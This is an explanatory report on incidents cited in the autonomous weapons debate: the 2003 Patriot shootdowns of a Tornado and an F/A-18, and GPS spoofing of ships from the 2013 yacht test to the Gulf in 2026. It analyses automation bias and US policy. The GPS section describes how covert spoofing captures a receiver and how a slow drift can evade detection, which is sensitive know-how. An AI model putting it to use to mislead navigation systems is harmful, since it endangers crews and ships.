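# Past incidents cited as evidence that autonomous and automated weapons can be spoofed or fail

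## Which incidents are cited, and what are they meant to prove?

An autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Governments, military officers, engineers and campaigners have argued over such weapons since the early 2010s. Much of the argument is moral and legal, about whether anyone should die without a person having chosen the target, and who is responsible afterwards. Another part is about whether armed forces can rely on these weapons when an enemy is trying to mislead them, or when the software meets a situation its designers did not foresee. Direct evidence is scarce. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons it has put through its own review of autonomy. People on both sides therefore cite older incidents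 involving related machines.

Writers often cite three sets of incidents. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries (ground-based radars and missile launchers for air defence) shot down two friendly aircraft. Since 2016, ships have picked up false signals imitating GPS, the US satellite navigation system, and have reported the wrong positions. In 2011, Iran claimed that it had captured a US RQ-170 reconnaissance drone by feeding it false GPS positions. Writers cite the Patriot case to argue that a machine can mistake a friend for an enemy and that its crew may not stop it. They cite the ships and the drone to argue that an outsider with a radio transmitter can mislead a machine about where it is.

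### Degrees of control

International forums have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and the everyday terms overlap. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes a loose scale of complexity. People tend to call simple machines such as toasters and mines automatic, and more complex rule-following machines, including many modern weapons, automated. Some reserve autonomous for machines that learn or adapt. But a machine's complexity doesn't determine how much control a person has over it. Mines are among the simplest weapons and explode without anyone's approval, while a sophisticated drone may need permission for every shot.

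For the three incidents, how much people control the system matters more than how complex it is. An automated weapon follows fixed rules to carry out set steps, such as classifying a radar track, while people supervise or approve. The Patriot is usually put in this category. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself. The ships are not weapons, and the RQ-170 is a remotely piloted aircraft, a drone that people fly over a radio link, often with an automatic routine for when the link drops.

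Specialists say a human is "in the loop" if the weapon fires only when a person approves, and "on the loop" if it fires unless a person stops it. Some weapons can run either way, and a battery is much closer to an autonomous weapon when it fires unless its crew steps in than when it waits for them to press a button. A person on the loop may have little control in practice. Scharre compares the role to having a steering wheel in a self-driving car, where a distracted passenger who could in theory grab the wheel at motorway speed has "merely the illusion of control".

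Jamming drowns a radio signal in noise so that the receiver loses it. Spoofing replaces the signal with a counterfeit that the receiver processes as real, so it reports a false position or time. A jammed receiver usually shows some sign that it has lost its fix, but a spoofed one may keep reporting false data without warning, and any autopilot connected to it will steer by that data.

### Deception and failure

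Arguments about these incidents often confuse two claims that need separate evidence. One is that an enemy can deceive a weapon, and the other is that a weapon can fail with no enemy involved. Scharre recounts two cases that show the difference. When eight American F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific, all their onboard computer systems shut down. There had been no attack; testing had not caught how the software would react to the line. In 2015, two hackers showed that they could take over the transmission, steering and brakes of certain cars on the road by exploiting a weakness that would not otherwise have affected how the cars drove.

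Accidental failures and deliberate spoofing also need different remedies. Better testing might have found the date line problem, and engineers could then have fixed it permanently. An enemy who finds a weakness can choose when to exploit it, exploit it again, and look for another once the first is fixed. A failure rate measured in peacetime is therefore a poor guide to how a weapon will perform against someone trying to fool it.

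Some incidents are neither spoofing nor quite malfunction, because the machine does roughly what its designers intended and people misread it. In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot handed control back to the pilots. The aircraft was flying normally, but the pilots misunderstood what it was doing and stalled it, and all 228 people aboard died. Scharre puts part of the blame on poor displays and on automation that was opaque even to trained pilots.

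### One flaw, many weapons

Scharre, who is not simply an opponent, makes the most developed form of the opponents' argument. According to a note in his *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), a commentary on the current US rules, he led the Pentagon working group that drafted the original version in 2012. In his 2016 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, he leaves law and morality aside, assumes that the weapon works properly under most conditions, and asks only how its risks differ from those of a similar weapon with a human in the loop.

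He starts from the premise that to control a machine that acts on its own, the operator must be able to predict what it will do and correct it when the prediction is wrong. Complexity makes prediction harder, and taking the human out of the loop makes correction slower or impossible. The harm from a fault depends on how destructive the weapon is and how long it can continue before someone stops it.

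Scharre compares four weapons that hunt enemy radars, two real and two hypothetical. He supposes that all four have the same fault, which makes them mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars. The American HARM is an anti-radiation missile, one that homes in on radar emissions. A crew fires it at a known or likely radar and it flies for about four and a half minutes, so it can hit a wrong target only if one is in its narrow field of view during that time. After one bad shot the crew can stop firing. The Harpy, a loitering munition, circles over a wide area for more than two and a half hours looking for radars to dive into. It has far more chances to find a wrong target, though each Harpy can hit only one, and it may be impossible to recall those already in the air. A hypothetical drone that searched just as widely but needed human approval before each shot would bring the danger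 down to about the level of the HARM. The other drone, without that requirement, could stay in the air for 8 to 24 hours and keep firing until it ran out of missiles.

Weapons of one type run the same software, so a flaw or hack that affects one will probably affect all of them. Soldiers also make terrible mistakes, but thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same one at once. Scharre's worst case is mass fratricide, in which large numbers of weapons attack their own side before anyone can intervene.

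Scharre thinks testing can reduce the danger but not remove it. He cites estimates that rigorous testing can cut software errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per thousand lines. At that rate, the F-35 fighter, with over 20 million lines, would still have about 2,000 to 10,000 errors, most of them presumably harmless. He also draws on "normal accident" theory, which holds that in complex systems whose parts act quickly on one another, rare accidents become inevitable given enough time. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the decisive faults and automatic responses took 13 seconds, but the operators needed eight minutes to discover one wrongly closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to discover another that had stuck open.

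This argument is strong on how bad a failure could be but weak on how likely one is. Scharre does not estimate the probability, and allows that it might be lower than for a weapon under human control. Many of his examples come from other kinds of machine, such as power stations, airliners and cars, and he says autonomous weapons generally did not exist in 2016. He wants militaries to weigh the danger of these weapons against their military advantage, and to pair people with machines wherever they can, but he does not conclude that states should ban them.

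Campaigners have still found the argument useful. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that seeks a treaty on these weapons, keeps a copy of the 2016 report on its website. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the current US rules an inadequate response to ethical, legal, accountability and security concerns. The incidents bear mainly on security. Someone who thinks it is wrong in principle for a machine to choose whom to kill would still think so if every weapon worked perfectly. The Congressional Research Service gives ethical concerns as the reason organisations are calling for regulation or a ban.

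Some people who do not object to the weapons themselves also worry about their reliability. In June 2026 Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator and former Marine, wrote to the US defence secretary that weaker safeguards would risk friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also raised a motive for deception that is mostly absent from the older literature. An adversary might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon to cause an accident on an ally's soil, because the United States could then lose its bases or overflight rights there.

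### The defenders' reply

Defenders argue that weapons without autonomy have the same problems. Every modern weapon contains software or electronics that can break or that an enemy can attack, and human operators also shoot the wrong target. Scharre grants both points. Some defenders expect machines to do better than people. Scharre cites the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who argued in 2015 that robots could reduce civilian casualties and that calls for a ban were premature. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) likewise holds that AI, adopted appropriately, enables precise operations that minimise harm to civilians.

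On this view, the remaining risk should be managed through testing and rules. The White House memorandum, which covers military and intelligence AI in general, requires testing and evaluation to ensure that systems are reliable and controllable, and also orders agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". An unnamed defence official, quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* in June 2026, said that responsibility lies with the human operator and the chain of command rather than the software, and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

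Much of the disagreement is over which number to look at. In an invented example, a thousand crews each fire once, and each has a one in a thousand chance of hitting the wrong target. On average that gives one wrong attack, and more than five would be very rare. If a thousand identical autonomous weapons replace the crews, they might all share a single fault, with a one in two thousand chance that the day's conditions trigger it in all of them. The average falls to half a wrong attack, so the machines look twice as safe. But that average comes entirely from the chance that all thousand go wrong on the same day. A defender who cites the average and a critic who cites the bad day can both be calculating correctly.

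Defenders of these weapons cite testing as the safeguard against such failures, but outsiders have little way to judge it. The official statements describe procedures and intentions, without published results showing how often a given weapon resists spoofing or how it behaves when it fails to.

### What the US rules require

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines a failure as any loss of intended function, whatever the cause. Its list of causes includes human error, coding errors, cyber-attacks, jamming, spoofing and decoys. The definition therefore covers both deception and malfunction, which makes sense for an engineer who has to guard against both but doesn't help anyone work out what a particular incident proves.

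The requirements include realistic testing against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. A weapon that cannot complete an attack within the time and area its operators intended must break off or get further instructions. Designers must provide cybersecurity, protection against tampering, displays that trained operators can readily understand, and clear procedures for switching functions off. Weapons that use AI must be resilient against "adversarial attacks and spoofing". Most new kinds of autonomous weapon also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, though the deputy defence secretary can waive this when there is an urgent military need.

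The department defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, and says this does not mean never engaging targets. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of policy on emerging capabilities, told reporters in January 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", as Breaking Defense (2023) reported. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop, despite the assurance an official gave NOTUS, and the department defines an autonomous weapon as one that can attack without further intervention by an operator.

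Only one of the three incidents involved a kind of system that the directive covers. The directive excludes unarmed platforms and anything that is not a weapon system, so it would not cover an RQ-170 on a reconnaissance flight or a merchant ship. It does cover air defence, but it exempts from the senior review supervised weapons that strike objects rather than people to defend bases against sudden or massed attacks. A Patriot battery set to fire automatically at incoming missiles would seem to fit that description, though the testing requirements would still apply.

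These rules may soon change. In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, but it is pressing ahead with the weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon plans to have a new command for drones and other unmanned systems operating by October 2027.

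### Four questions for each case

An incident can be real without supporting the conclusion people draw from it. Four questions help identify the error in the inference.

1. Did it happen as told? An inquiry with access to the crew and the equipment counts for more than the word of a government that gains from being believed.

2. Was an enemy deceiving the system? If nobody was, the case may say a good deal about testing and training, but it cannot show that weapons are easy to spoof.

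3. Did the machine or a person decide to fire or steer? A false position on a screen does harm only when an autopilot or a human acts on it. And if a person gave the order on bad information from a machine, the case is evidence against trusting a human in the loop too readily, which is awkward for those who offer that human as the safeguard.

4. Does the lesson carry over to present weapons? Engineers may since have repaired the fault, or newer designs may not depend on the part that failed. The lesson can also grow with time. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026, reports that some weapons can now operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy keep a person involved. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, from the same year, argues for treating the software-run chain from finding a target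 to striking it as a weapon in its own right. If that is where the decisions now lie, an old failure in how a machine classified a target may matter more today than the age of the hardware suggests.

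## Why did Patriot batteries shoot down friendly aircraft in 2003?

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a US Army Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado over Kuwait and killed both crew members. (Official accounts use Greenwich time and so date it 22 March.) On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, in central Iraq, and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Both countries held formal inquiries, and the Patriot shootdowns are the best documented of the three sets of incidents. The investigators broadly agree about the Tornado, but accounts of the F/A-18 differ on whether anyone meant to fire, which matters a good deal for the argument about autonomous weapons.

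### How a Patriot battery decides to fire

A Patriot battery's radar tracks objects in the air, and its computer classifies each one from its flight path and other characteristics. In semi-automatic mode, the computer ranks the threats, and a person must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires at anything that meets its criteria unless the crew stop it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) reports that the crew can also abort a missile in flight. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led the Army's study of the human factors in the shootdowns.

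Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly and a computer is much more likely to confuse them with enemy missiles. The Army therefore initially told crews not to use automatic mode. In 1991, crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, and the Army became convinced that it worked. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, found that official guidance from 2002 made automatic mode the default.

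The battery can also check whether an aircraft is friendly using identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which sends a coded radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, and there was also an encrypted one, Mode 4. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly. If no reply comes, the aircraft may be hostile, its equipment may have failed, or the battery may lack the right codes.

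### The Tornado

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. Ground crew had tested its Mode 4 equipment before the flight and found nothing wrong. But the Royal Air Force inquiry, summarised in the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any challenge during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning.

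The pilot began his descent at about 18,000 feet, and the aircraft's path then matched the profile of an anti-radiation missile, a direct threat to the battery's radar. The criteria in the Patriot's computer made such a match easy because they covered the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide. The inquiry thought the Army should have narrowed the criteria to the missiles Iraq was known to have.

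The battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They challenged it by IFF and got no answer. Their Mode 4 equipment was working, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes. If the Tornado's IFF had lost power, it presumably would not have answered a Mode 1 challenge either, but the inquiry still held that the missing codes made the accident more likely. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track once the Tornado's path changed.

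The inquiry named eight contributory factors:

- the criteria for classifying anti-radiation missiles
- the rules of engagement for those missiles
- firing doctrine and crew training
- "autonomous" operation of the battery
- the battery's IFF procedures
- the fault in the Tornado's IFF
- air routes planned without regard to where the Patriots were
- misleading instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF

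Only the classification criteria plainly concern the weapon's software, and the computer seems to have applied them correctly. People had set them too broadly.

The word "autonomous" in that list is used in the military sense, meaning that the crew was operating on its own. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider picture of friendly air traffic. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* repeats the phrase in its list of causes, where a reader could easily misread it as meaning that the weapon was running itself. The article later describes the missing equipment, but it also holds that automation was "likely sufficient on its own" to cause the loss. The British findings don't support that, because the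 inquiry concluded that a working Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the shot.

US Central Command, the American headquarters for the region, mainly blamed the aircraft's failed IFF. Its officials said the failure led the Patriot to misidentify the Tornado, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). They found no negligence and said the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within its rules. But a transponder can fail on any flight, and a safety system that lets one such failure kill an aircrew is a poor one. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), a Massachusetts Institute of Technology thesis, attributes the loss to weak controls at several levels, from the battery up to the commands that shared the airspace. On this approach, an accident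 can happen even when every component works as designed, because the components interact unsafely.

The British and American summaries both describe a crew that fired, but it remains unclear how much the crew decided. The British inquiry gave the crew's decision time as about a minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. The British figure is probably better, because the inquiry was reconstructing the event from flight data and witness statements, whereas Hawley mentions his figure in passing. The Ministry of Defence did not say which mode the battery was in. Hawley connects both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode, but Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the shot.

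### The F/A-18

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives the main points of a summary of findings that Central Command published in December 2004. Two F/A-18s were returning to their carrier when a Patriot battery identified one of them as an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also classified it as a missile. Seconds later, another battery closer to the front detected the jet, also mistook it for a missile, and concluded that it was heading for the battery and the unit it was defending. The operators became more confident in each identification because of the others. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. Central Command did not explain how three sets of operators mistook an aircraft for a much faster missile. It decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

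In Hawley's 2017 account, by contrast, commanders wanted a second check before any shot after the loss of the Tornado, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby but left the batteries in automatic mode. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at the battalion command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare to fire, and either did not know or did not remember that a ready launcher in automatic mode would fire at once. The interceptor flew towards the false track, switched on its seeker, and picked up the F/A-18.

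The Center for Naval Analyses, a US research organisation, gave another explanation in 2019. Brookings quotes its conclusion that the Patriot recommended firing and the operator approved "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him".

The two accounts can be partly reconciled. If the director gave an order meant as preparation and it caused a launch, an official summary might well call it an order to launch. But the accounts still conflict on whether the radar misclassified the jet or detected something that wasn't there, and on whether a person approved the shot. Hawley's version explains more than Central Command's, including how a missile could appear where there was only an aircraft. However, he was writing fourteen years later, and in 2007 he had described the F/A-18 simply as misclassified. He also doesn't explain why the other battery reported the same missile.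 On either account, agreement between the two batteries was weak confirmation because they used the same equipment and could share a fault, which is the problem that worries Scharre on a larger scale.

If Hawley is right, this is the only one of the two shootdowns in which a weapon fired without anyone intending it to. Commanders had added a human check, but it failed because of how it interacted with a mode they had left on. An Army board still recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, arguing that he could have aborted the missile in flight, but Hawley thought this judgment relied on hindsight.

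No published investigation blamed Iraqi deception for either loss. The Tornado's IFF was faulty, and nobody has suggested that the interference in Hawley's account was deliberate. An enemy might try to create a false track, but the 2003 cases are not evidence that any enemy has succeeded.

### Two wrong shots out of how many?

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee of outside advisers to the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the whole campaign. It found that the batteries engaged all nine enemy ballistic missiles that threatened areas under Patriot protection. The Board judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. None of the missiles caused damage or loss of life.

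Over 30 days in 2003, Patriot batteries made 11 engagements, two of which (18%) were against friendly aircraft. The Army called that rate unacceptable. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, so the batteries shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 sorties.

The 18% is the share of Patriot engagements that targeted friendly aircraft. It depends heavily on how many missiles the enemy launches. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles instead of nine, and the batteries had made the same two mistakes, the share would have dropped to about 0.2% without any improvement in the system. The one in 20,500 is the average risk to a coalition flight. It probably understates the risk to pilots near a battery, because the total includes flights that no Patriot was in a position to shoot at. Both figures are based on only two events, so chance could have made either one much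 too high or too low.

The Board attributed the shootdowns mainly to how far friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles, by more than 4,000 to one. With around 60 batteries deployed, there were millions of opportunities to misjudge a friendly aircraft, so even a very small error rate would eventually kill someone. The Army had set up the system for a heavy missile attack, which never came. Its operating protocol was "largely automatic", and its crews had learned to trust the software. The Board also found that Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. In addition, air defence systems did not reliably share what they detected, so a battery could be "very much alone".

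The sometimes-cited count of three Patriot friendly-fire incidents comes from the Board. It includes two cases in which Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft and one in which a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery because the aircraft's crew mistook it for an enemy missile site.

### What opponents and defenders take from it

Opponents of autonomous weapons cite the 2003 shootdowns as evidence that human supervisors may have little real control. The usual explanation is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Hawley's 2007 study found that the Army had encouraged this bias through a Patriot culture that emphasised "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question", and through training that consisted largely of set drills. Earlier tests had shown that the system sometimes misclassified tracks, but this information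 did not reach trainees. A general described the operator's job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever the rules require.

The evidence for this is good, although the Tornado is a less clear example than it looks. Even a more sceptical crew would have had little to check the computer against, because they had no IFF response and a poor link to headquarters. If the symbol on the screen had been right, waiting might have killed them.

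The case is also weak support for putting a human in the loop, because operators can be wrong when the automated system is right. Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot with Aegis, a similar system that the US Navy runs with more emphasis on human judgement. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. The system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending.

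Defenders can point to the nine missiles and to the speed at which Patriots must act. Hawley accepts that intercepting a ballistic missile is too fast and complicated for a person to direct each step, and that many missiles at once could overwhelm a crew. Taking the decision to fire away from the batteries also had a drawback. After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force barred Patriots from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this effectively took them out of the war, since permission would often have come too late, and that it was luck that Iraq fired no more missiles for them to intercept.

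The need for speed is a weaker defence of the Tornado shootdown. By the British account, the Patriot crew had a minute, and using more of it would probably have saved the aircraft. The nine successes were also against relatively slow missiles that, unlike the Scuds of 1991, did not break up in flight, although the Board thought their short range made them fairly demanding targets. Success against real missiles also does not measure how well the system recognises friendly aircraft, because a battery that fired at everything would have engaged all nine too.

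Hawley thinks some threats require highly automated air defence, but he places current systems in a "dangerous middle ground", too unreliable to leave alone and too fast and opaque for a bored supervisor to correct. He wants crews to have much longer and harder training, and to learn by experience to recognise when the system is wrong. He also wants engineers to be able to change the design after watching people use it. He had warned the Army about most of this in 1992.

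### What the Army changed

The Army acted on some of the lessons of 2003 by adding oversight to the decision to fire, using similar incidents in training, and teaching operators to question the computer's classifications. Brookings reports that a later Army manual allows crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, to reduce the risk of fratricide. Crews still typically engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode. The manual-mode rule would not necessarily have saved either aircraft, because the computer had misclassified one as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile.

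Hawley found in 2007 that similar friendly-fire errors were still "all-too-frequent" in an operational test of new Patriot software, and that they were mostly ignored in the request to release the software. Ten years later he wrote that such errors still occurred in tests, particularly when events did not follow the script. Training was not much longer, and the Army still moved operators on before they became proficient.

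### Friendly fire since 2024

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea during operations against the Houthis in Yemen. Both aviators survived. According to *Iran war* (Abraham, 2026), the Navy's investigation, published a year later, found that the units involved had trained together too little, had weak internal checks and did not work well as a group. These problems closely resemble the organisational failures of 2003, though the Navy has a different approach to automation.

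An American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026, and the pilot ejected safely. Central Command's preliminary finding is "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (CBS News, *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz*, 2026). A US official confirmed that American forces had fired on the jet (Toropin, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, 2026), but it is unclear whether they hit it directly (Slayton, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, 2026). The full investigation continues, and there is no public finding yet on whether software played a part.

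The loss of three American F-15Es over Kuwait on 2 March 2026 shows how quickly people can draw a lesson about machines from an unexplained accident. All six crew survived. That day, CENTCOM blamed Kuwaiti air defences and said that the cause was under investigation (*Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe*, 2026). On 4 March, The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) reported that an unnamed US official quoted in The Wall Street Journal had blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18. Ryan, in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, adds that a single jet may have fired three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace.

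New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026), published on 5 March, mentions the report about the F/A-18 but favours what it calls the general consensus that a Patriot was responsible, and cites the 2003 shootdowns as precedents. No official finding on the cause appears to have followed. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, lists the three jets as lost to friendly fire and gives no explanation. If the press reports about the F/A-18 are right, a pilot made the mistake, and the case is not evidence about automated air defence.

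## What does the GPS spoofing of ships show?

The Patriot shootdowns involved no known enemy deception. The evidence of deception is much stronger for ships. Since 2016, false GPS signals have given well over a thousand ships the wrong position. But most were merchant vessels with people on the bridge, and it is much harder to show that the false signals harmed any of them.

### How a false signal takes over a receiver

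A GPS receiver calculates its position from the time that signals take to arrive from several satellites about 20,000 kilometres away. The signals are very faint when they reach the ground. Bhatti and Humphreys explain in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals* that civilian signals are easy to imitate because their format is public, their content is largely predictable, and they carry no proof of who sent them. Military signals are encrypted and resist imitation. An attacker can therefore broadcast imitations of all the civilian satellite signals from a single antenna. If the imitations line up with the real signals at first and then grow slightly stronger, the receiver starts to follow them. The attacker then gradually shifts their timing, which moves the calculated position away from the true one.

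A cruder attacker skips the alignment and swamps the real signals, so the displayed position suddenly jumps. *Above Us Only Stars* (2019), a study by the American non-profit research group C4ADS, classes this as denial-of-service spoofing, because users can usually tell that something is wrong and lose the use of GPS. The study reserves the term "deception" for covert spoofing that fools both the receiver and the person relying on it. Most of the spoofing that ships have reported looks like denial of service, perhaps partly because a deceived crew would not know there was anything to report.

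### The yacht test

The best-known demonstration of covert spoofing took place in June 2013. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, and his team were guests aboard the *White Rose of Drachs*, a 65-metre yacht. They broadcast false signals from its upper deck towards the GPS antennas above the bridge. According to UT Austin, the yacht was about 30 miles off Italy, too far out to check its position against the coast by radar.

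The captain had to keep the yacht within 200 metres of a planned line. The team made the reported position drift sideways, as if an ocean current were pushing the yacht, and the captain steered to correct it. The chart showed a straight course while the yacht was turning away from it, and no alarm sounded. The false drift began at half a metre per second, which builds up an error of 200 metres in about seven minutes. The team then raised it to two metres per second until the yacht was 700 metres off its line, and held the yacht on a parallel track.

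Afterwards, Bhatti and Humphreys ran the recorded data through detection software they had designed. It predicts the ship's position from its heading and speed, and raises an alarm if the GPS position differs by more than wind, currents and normal error would explain. If it checks too often, the false movement between checks is too small to stand out, but checking too rarely lets the attacker finish between checks. The best interval for the yacht was about 250 seconds. They tried five starting times for the checks. The software never caught the slow drift before the error passed 200 metres, but in four of the five runs it caught the fast drift before the error passed 700 metres.

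A spoofing attack is much easier to hide where a small position error is dangerous. Bhatti and Humphreys calculated that, with the detection software set to allow one false alarm a month, the hardest attacks to detect would succeed more than nine times in ten if an error of 400 metres or less could endanger the ship. They would almost always fail if it took an error of seven kilometres.

The test shows that covert spoofing can work on a real ship with ordinary navigation equipment, but not that it is easy to do from the shore. The transmitter was on board with a clear view of the real satellites, and the captain had agreed to take part. A distant attacker would presumably have to track the ship closely to line up the false signals. Human control didn't help in this test. Like the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, the captain had little to check the machine against, and his own corrections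 took the yacht off course.

### The Black Sea in 2017

On 22 June 2017 the master of a ship near Novorossiysk, a Russian port on the Black Sea, told the US Coast Guard that his GPS position was wrong by 25 nautical miles. The Coast Guard found nothing wrong with the satellites and advised him to check his software updates. He replied that his equipment had passed its self-tests and that all the ships in the area, more than 20, had the same problem. For a few days the receiver had placed his ship near Gelendzhik airport, while rating the position as safe to within 100 metres. Dana Goward, who heads the Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation, which campaigns on the weaknesses of satellite navigation, published the exchange in *Mass GPS Spoofing Attack in Black Sea?* (2017).

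The master also sent photographs. One showed a paper chart with the ship's real and reported positions. Another showed a radar screen with many contacts from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which ships use to broadcast their identity and GPS position, but no matching radar echoes. The most telling photograph showed the receiver's status page, which listed the antenna as 39 metres under water, the same high signal strength for every satellite, and a 97% error rate in the incoming data, where less than 10% is normal. Signals from satellites in different parts of the sky normally vary in strength, so identical readings suggest a single transmitter.

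The US Maritime Administration's public alert called the incident unconfirmed. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Black Sea Spoofing* reports that Humphreys found the master's account and pictures "quite convincing". Logs from affected ships showed their positions jumping between the sea and an airport. The evidence is strong because it includes the account of someone on board who knew where he really was. The number of ships is less certain, since the master had checked with only three of them by radio. He was never fooled, although the receiver indicated that its position was good.

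### Protecting a president

C4ADS then searched for the same pattern on a larger scale, using AIS records from January 2013 to November 2018 to find ships that reported being at civilian airports. Its analysts compared these ships' tracks with those of other ships to rule out faulty equipment. They found 9,883 reports of false airport positions from 1,311 ships, an average of between seven and eight per ship. The earliest was in February 2016.

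Much of this spoofing seems intended to protect Russian leaders and official sites from drones. Brief episodes in remote places coincided with visits by President Putin, including two to the bridge at Kerch in Crimea, while longer ones took place near official residences. The use of airports as false positions also fits this purpose, because many commercial drones are programmed not to fly near airports, and a false airport position can make them land or turn away. Russian-flagged ships were among the most affected, which suggests that ships were not the intended targets. The link to Putin is circumstantial, but it recurs in so many remote places that it is hard to attribute to chance.

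The count is probably too low, because the method can find spoofing only where ships are present and the false position is an airport. More than 94% of the activity was near Gelendzhik, Sochi and Saint Petersburg, but C4ADS warns that heavy shipping near some of these places may have skewed this distribution.

### The Gulf since 2025

Spoofing on a similar scale reached the Gulf during the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. *Middle East on the Precipice*, by Windward, which sells ship tracking, reports an average of 972 affected ships a day between 15 and 18 June, with a peak of 1,155. Bloomberg Law's *Nearly 1,000 Ships’ GPS Jammed Near Iran Daily, Navy Group Says* (2025) cites a French naval liaison centre's average of 970 a day since 13 June. It is unclear whether the two counts are independent.

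After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Windward counted more than 1,100 ships affected by GPS interference in 24 hours. Windward's *GPS Jamming Disrupts 1,100 Ships in the Middle East Gulf* describes ships that appeared to be at airports, at a nuclear power plant, or circling at sea. An analyst at Kpler, an energy data firm, told AFP that about 1,000 ships were affected, around half of those in the area, as SpaceWar reported. But Windward put the number of vessels in the area at roughly 10,000, so its share would be about a ninth. The firms must be defining the area differently or counting different kinds of vessel.

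In mid-March JMIC (2026), a naval information centre for merchant shipping, reported several hundred vessels with abnormal positions. It counted commercial ships of over 1,000 gross tons whose reported movements implied speeds above 30 knots. This method detects sudden jumps well but would miss a slow, covert drift like the yacht's. On 12 November JMIC (2026) reported that interference persisted in the Strait of Hormuz and had increased in the Gulf. Five days later *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (Harding, 2026) reported that up to 1,000 ships a day were affected and that shipping companies were retraining crews in traditional navigation techniques.

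Many of these reports use "jamming" for both lost signals and false positions, so a total that combines the two doesn't show how many ships had receivers that reported a false position as real.

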